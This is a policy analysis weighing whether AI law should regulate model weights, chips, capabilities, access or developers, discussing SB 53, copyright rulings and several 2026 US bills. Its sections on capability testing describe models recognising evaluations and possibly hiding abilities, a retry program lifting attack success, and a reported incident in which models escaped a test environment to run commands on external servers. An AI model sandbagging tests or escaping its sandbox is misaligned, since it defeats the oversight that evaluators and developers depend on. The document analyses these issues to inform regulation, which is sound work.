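Since January 2025, California's consumer privacy law has listed AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" among the formats in which personal information can exist. The state's SB 53 defines a weight as a numerical parameter. The two laws are consistent because SB 53 describes the form of the file, while the privacy law describes what someone can get out of it.

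### What this means for a rule about parameters

The rulings answer several different questions about one file.

| Source | What decides the matter | If a song or phone number can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| *Junger* (US, 2000) | Whether code expresses ideas as well as performing a function | Makes little difference |
| *Getty* (London, 2025) | Whether the weights store a copy | Left open, because Getty conceded that they didn't |
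| *GEMA* rulings (Munich, 2025 and 2026) | Whether people can make the work perceptible again | The weights are a copy of the song |
| Hamburg paper (2024) | Whether the weights contain a record of a person | The output is personal data, but the model isn't |
| Data Protection Board (2024) | Whether extraction is more than insignificantly likely | The model is probably not anonymous |

Defining weights as parameters in law does not conflict with any of these classifications, as long as nobody reads "numerical parameter" as "mere number". The difficulty comes from the duties that other laws attach to the same file.

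If weights are stolen, for example, SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only after someone dies or is injured. If the weights hold personal data, the theft may also be a data breach under the GDPR, which generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the authorities unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The contractor's secret copying of 5% of a model might therefore have to be reported under the GDPR but not under SB 53.

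A songwriter could also get a court order against the publication of an open-weight model that no security agency has the power to stop. No US export rule now restricts open weights as such, and the EU AI Act doesn't require permission to release them. But under the Munich court's reasoning, posting a model that can reproduce a copyrighted song's lyrics counts as distributing the song, and a German company that downloads the file makes another copy. Quantizing the model wouldn't change this if the smaller file can still reproduce the lyrics.

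Deletion can also clash with record-keeping. Dated checkpoints help a developer prove that it trained its own model, yet a copyright or privacy order may require it to destroy them. A drafter can deal with both problems in two sentences:

> This definition does not determine whether model weights are expression, a copy of a work or personal data under any other law. If another law requires a developer to delete weights that this act requires it to keep, the developer must ask the relevant court or authority whether it may keep one sealed copy as evidence.

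Under the first sentence, a company can't cite a security statute in a copyright case as proof that its model contains only numbers, and the government can't cite the statute as proof that weights aren't speech.

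## Choosing what to control: weights, computing power or capabilities

The rules described so far attach their duties to weights, but many use other criteria, such as training compute, test results or the developer's revenue, to decide which weights are covered. A legislature could regulate any of these directly, or it could regulate what customers do with a model. The choice depends on whether officials can see and count what they are regulating, whether they can deny anyone access to it, at what stage of a model's life the control would apply, and who would pay for the control.

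### Weights and chips

The case for controlling weights is that one set of files holds the result of everything a developer spends on chips, data and research. A company can keep those files on a few servers that it owns or rents. If it keeps them secure, outsiders can't run the model on their own machines for any purpose, including ones nobody has thought of yet. So the law's drafters don't need to predict what the model can do, and the developer pays most of the cost.

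Officials can inspect the servers authorized to hold the weights, but they can't count unauthorized copies. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls weights a far harder target for export controls than physical equipment. Controls on weights also take effect late, because the weights aren't worth stealing until training is well under way.

Chips are easier to control than weights in most respects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for regulating them. Large data centres are easy to detect because they need a lot of land and electricity. Officials can count chips, and a chip one company is using is not available to another. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and all of them depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A government can therefore control the supply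 at a few points, which is impossible with data or algorithms.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a rule based on large amounts of compute automatically spares small developers, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Regulators could also act earlier with compute than with any other control. Caputo (2025) explains that researchers could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources used in pretraining, so a government could prepare for a model before it existed.

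The advantage shrinks once training ends. With the figures used earlier, performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, while running the 2.2-trillion-weight Model A at 4 bits per weight takes 14. Officials can find a cluster of 32,000 chips much more easily than one of 14. Caputo also warned that progress was starting to depend less on pretraining, which weakens any forecast based on pretraining.

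Chip controls also affect many people who will never train a dangerous model, because they buy or rent the same chips for ordinary work. Stout describes the American restrictions as expensive speed bumps that have pushed Chinese companies to replace American suppliers. That is a drawback, although a delay can be valuable if the government uses it to prepare.

### Capabilities, use and developers

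People worry about what AI models can do, so the most direct rule would regulate capabilities. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Hooker still saw a role for compute, but recommended thresholds that change with the technology and a measure of risk that combines several indicators.

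Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to go further and have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, updating the definition regularly. Maldonado notes that the EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. An American agency would have more trouble defending a changing definition in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the end of *Chevron* deference, under which judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to give the agency this power explicitly.

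Developers have proposed measures of their own. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, because pretraining loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check these measurements from inside the company.

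Stout would regulate access instead. The company that runs an API can see new accounts, payments, proxy connections and patterns of questions long before a regulator can, so it can usually prevent misuse at the lowest cost. The government's accusation against Moonshot AI concerned fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, which a ban on open weights would not have stopped.

Stout's own example shows how hard this job is. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. A provider would see the suspicious total only after linking the accounts. A rule on access must therefore require providers to look for groups of accounts as well as unusual individual ones.

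Rules on how customers use AI can become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite Texas's House Bill 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, insurance and other services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late for a model that deceives its users, since users can't detect a problem that arose in training.

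Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the company. Drug regulators, by contrast, can focus on the product because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

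A rule about the company can cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to guard a training method that would let a foreign state build its own powerful models. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below every compute threshold, or employ a saboteur.

A spending trigger can miss a small, efficient developer. At the earlier price of about $139 million for 10^26 operations, a company could complete five such training runs for $695 million and have $305 million left for salaries and experiments before reaching the $1 billion limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the trigger less often. That expectation was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes less reliable as the cost of training a capable model falls.

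A self-regulatory organisation could regulate developers instead of an ordinary government agency. An article in Lawfare describes one whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American securities brokers, as a precedent. An AI equivalent could hire engineers who understand the models, but its members would have an interest in weak rules.

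| Object | Can officials see and count it? | Can they withhold it? | When the control acts | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Authorised copies only | Until they leak or the developer publishes them | From the first useful checkpoint | Developers |
| Chips | Large clusters, but hardly a few rented chips | Yes, apart from smuggling | Before training, and again when someone runs a model at scale | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers |
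| Capabilities | Only by testing | Only by withholding the model | Late in training or afterwards | Developers and government testers |
| Access and use | Providers can see their own customers | Yes, one account at a time | After the model goes into service | Providers and users |
| Developers | Yes, from company records | They can halt a company's work | At every stage | A few large companies |

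### Why the same weights can do more

What a model can do depends on its weights, but also on how long it works on a problem, which tools it has, and how many copies work together. This makes it harder to choose what to control, because testing a weights file once isn't enough for officials to decide how strictly to control it.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning in *s1* (2025). They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked problems. Then, without changing the weights again, they stopped the model from finishing its answer and added the word "Wait", which often made it check its work. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

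The effect is larger on long tasks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AISI tested seven models with different limits on how much text they could generate during a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes more money but no extra skill from the attacker, increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at the lower limit, so a 59% increase would take it to between 15 and 16.

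Copies can also divide the work. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team of its models, with Claude Opus 4 directing several copies of Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on a research test. Such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic both designed the test and sells the tokens. Still, the improvement did not require training a new model.

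Simple software can matter even more than the number of copies. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attack, its chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

Now an engineer adds a short program that notices a failed step and lets the model try it once more. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time if the attempts are independent:

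$$0.9975^{32} \approx 0.92$$

The chance of a complete attack has gone from 19% to 92% with the same weights. A rule that covers models with at least a 50% chance would give a different answer for the same file, depending on whether the tester had written the program. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a model often repeats its own mistake, so the true gain would be smaller.)

The benefit of extra attempts depends on being able to recognise success. Extra attempts help a hacker more than they help a novice in biology, because a program can easily check whether it has broken into a server but can't easily check whether instructions for growing a virus would work.

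Later training changes the weights but can leave measurements from the first stage unchanged. oaoage lists the figures that Anthropic's Kaplan published, with capability measured by the AECI index. A lower loss is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
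| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four OpenAI models but came third on the index. A legal limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3. According to oaoage, Anthropic also warned that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so Claude's losses in the table can't be compared with OpenAI's.

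Weights still matter, because more time and better tools help a strong model much more than a weak one, and people can use those resources only with a model they can run. But a rule that classifies a weights file by the model's capability has to state the test conditions, including the time and tools allowed.

### What capability tests can't show

A capability test shows the minimum a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough to get its best performance. Testers call this work *elicitation*. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) made separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and for agents with carefully chosen tools and prompts. On a test of repairing real software, the forecast scores for early 2026 were 54% and 87%. With a legal threshold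 of 70%, a developer could stay below the limit by testing with little elicitation.

Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose a tester asks a model to carry out a dangerous task 40 times and it never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 7% would produce that result about 5% of the time, because

$$0.93^{40} \approx 0.055$$

At that rate, someone who can try the same task 100 times has a better than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester can run more attempts too, but a realistic test may involve people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests in which novices carry out a simulated core part of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Testers can't repeat such a test a thousand times for each new checkpoint.

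Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, was a standard measure of AI progress for years. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, and that scores can't rise much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If a legislature had set a threshold of 95%, no model would ever have crossed it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some limit. A test that every leading model passes can't show this. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved, but failing to solve one would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

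A model may also notice that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Models had to say which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones can probably tell more often.

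A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, in which case its score would be too low and testers couldn't tell from the score alone. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss, because training tends to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when asked. To do this, an outside tester needs either the weights or a developer willing to do the training. A law about capabilities can therefore still depend on access to the weights.

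Timing is the other difficulty. Developers can test checkpoints during training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that this is when a model's capabilities are hardest to measure. A final answer comes after the company has paid for training and created a file worth stealing. They also warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. For example, a company that never tested its model for biology skills would have no bad result to report.

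These problems mostly affect the use of tests to show that a model is safe. A drafter can respond by letting a test that finds a dangerous capability bring a model under the law, without letting a test that finds none exempt it. The EU allows both, since a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts such arguments, it should at least ask how many times the developer tried to elicit the capabilities, with which tools, and whether anyone fine-tuned the model first.

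### Five harms and five controls

The table takes five ways in which an advanced model could cause harm and asks how much each control would help.

| Harm | Weights | Chips | Capabilities | Access and use | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights | Main protection | Limit how widely the thief can run them | Tests show which files need most protection | No help after the theft | Staff checks and protection of training methods |
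| A hostile developer trains its own model | No help | Main protection | No help, since it won't share results | Can slow distillation | No help if it is abroad |
| A customer misuses a paid service | No help | Little help | Tests show what to block | Main protection | Can require monitoring |
| Someone misuses a published model | Only before publication | Some help with large models | Main protection, if testing comes before publication | Some help through websites and cloud companies | Only before publication |
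| The developer itself uses a model dangerously before release | Little help | Records can show what it is running | Tests can come before internal use | Rules about customers don't apply | Main protection |

No control is the main protection in more than two rows of the table. Controlling weights is a poor choice by this comparison only if a legislature expects it to cover every case. Weights are the best thing to control against theft, which is also the case where the other controls help least beforehand.

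A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Running 100 copies of Model A at 4 bits per weight takes 1,400 chips, and running 10,000 copies takes 140,000. Each copy can handle many conversations at once, so 100 copies are enough for a serious intelligence operation, but they may not be enough for an economy-wide research programme. Chip controls therefore limit how much harm a theft can do, while a security rule is meant to prevent that harm.

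The second harm is the hardest for a single country to address. A hostile developer has no reason to follow another country's security standards or publish honest test results, and its own government may be helping it. Export controls on chips are almost the only rule that can directly affect its training, and they stop working once the developer can buy good chips at home or rent them abroad without anyone checking.

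Dangerous use inside a company is the easiest harm to overlook, because the developer doesn't publish, sell or export anything. OpenAI disclosed a case in July 2026. According to Stout, its models used several previously unknown software flaws during an internal security test to escape the test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Perfect security for the weights would not have prevented this, because the staff who ran the models were allowed to do so, and a rule that applies from the day of release would have taken effect too late.

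Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making more of what happens inside a company visible by having each developer record how many chip-hours every job uses and what the job is for, then publish totals. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power in normal times. Under an agreement to slow down, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They accept that a company could cheat the basic version, but estimate that stronger audits would keep the error to about 6%.

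Someone would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition broad enough to include some harmless work, because they think a company would otherwise rename its research to avoid the limit. The limit would apply to developers and use chips as evidence, and it could work even if training compute became a poor guide to any one model's capabilities.

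Adding a layer helps only if it can catch what another layer has missed. Suppose a compute threshold covers 70% of dangerous models and a spending threshold covers 80%, and the two are independent. If a law applies only when a model meets both, it covers

$$0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

or 56% of them. If meeting either is enough, the law misses only the models that both tests miss, and covers

$$1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.94$$

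or 94%. Developers that spend more also tend to use more compute, so the real difference would be smaller, but the direction is the same. California's heavier duties require both a large training run and high revenue. China's draft needs only one of its three tests. A legislature that wants to spare small companies can do it by making their duties lighter, which leaves the wider coverage in place.

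The same problem arises when a compute threshold determines who has to test for dangerous capabilities. Models below the threshold are exempt, so the required tests miss any dangerous model that the threshold misses.

### What current bills choose

Bills in Congress use all five objects. The oldest of those described here, a 2025 bill on evaluating AI risks, uses compute. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but both houses would have to approve it by joint resolution. This would protect developers from a sudden change but could keep an old threshold in place for years. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would instead regulate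 physical infrastructure, banning new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, uses weights most directly. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights, and details of how to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Officials could then fine-tune the model and choose their own tools, which they can't do fully through an API. But 21 days is short for a serious test, and the agency would hold copies of every American developer's best model in one place. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could afford.

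Two U.S. House proposals focus on developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, places duties on "very large frontier developers", counts their spending on AI development and provides for independent assessments. The earlier discussion draft of the Great American AI Act has the same compute threshold as California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers and would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

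*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, has an unusual definition of an AI model: "the set of parameter values or weights" that define a mathematical function. This excludes the architecture, the tools and the program that retries failed steps. The definition suits a rule about theft, but an assessment that covers only the weights may miss much of what the finished system can do. A draft statute by Ball lists the ways a developer can provide a model, including open weights, hosted access and installation on a customer's device. Duties could then differ depending on whether a customer has a copy of the weights on a phone or uses the model through a website.

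The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) takes a middle course on capabilities by requiring the responsible secretary to give particular weight to what a model can do when setting reporting thresholds. These numerical thresholds can change, and the secretary must explain them in a public regulation.

#### The "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies on capabilities more than any of these. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, which partly answers the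 problem of weak elicitation. The act would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks a ban.

The American bill would apply long before superintelligence exists, because it also forbids any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping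 to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

The argument for such a list is that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late. If AI that speeds up research quickly leads to much stronger AI, officials may have little time between the first warning and the finished system. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. A rule about weights cannot address this, because the change is in how the developer uses the model.

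Reason's main objection is that the ban would cover models already in use. The sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that is hard to guarantee under the text Reason describes, because a chatbot that bluffs in a card game has some capacity to deceive humans. The word "capacity" also has no clear limit, because the same weights can do more with extra time and tools.

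The bill would also cover weights, because it forbids possessing a banned system as well as developing, funding or deploying one. A person who downloaded an open-weight model that can write working exploits might be breaking the law by keeping the file, even if they used it harmlessly. The bill covers both reckless and intentional violations, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

That last feature partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers would avoid testing, since a company that knows a model is probably dangerous and refuses to check may be acting recklessly. But a hobbyist with a downloaded file has no practical way to check for six traits.

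The sponsors could keep the idea but narrow the text. Each trait needs a comparison, such as research that goes at least twice as fast as it would without AI, and a stated limit on the time, tools and number of copies that testers may use. The law could first require a developer whose model crosses the threshold to stop increasing its capabilities and report to the new department, with criminal penalties for those who continue. If the model's weights are already public, the duty would have to fall on the companies that host them or run them at scale.
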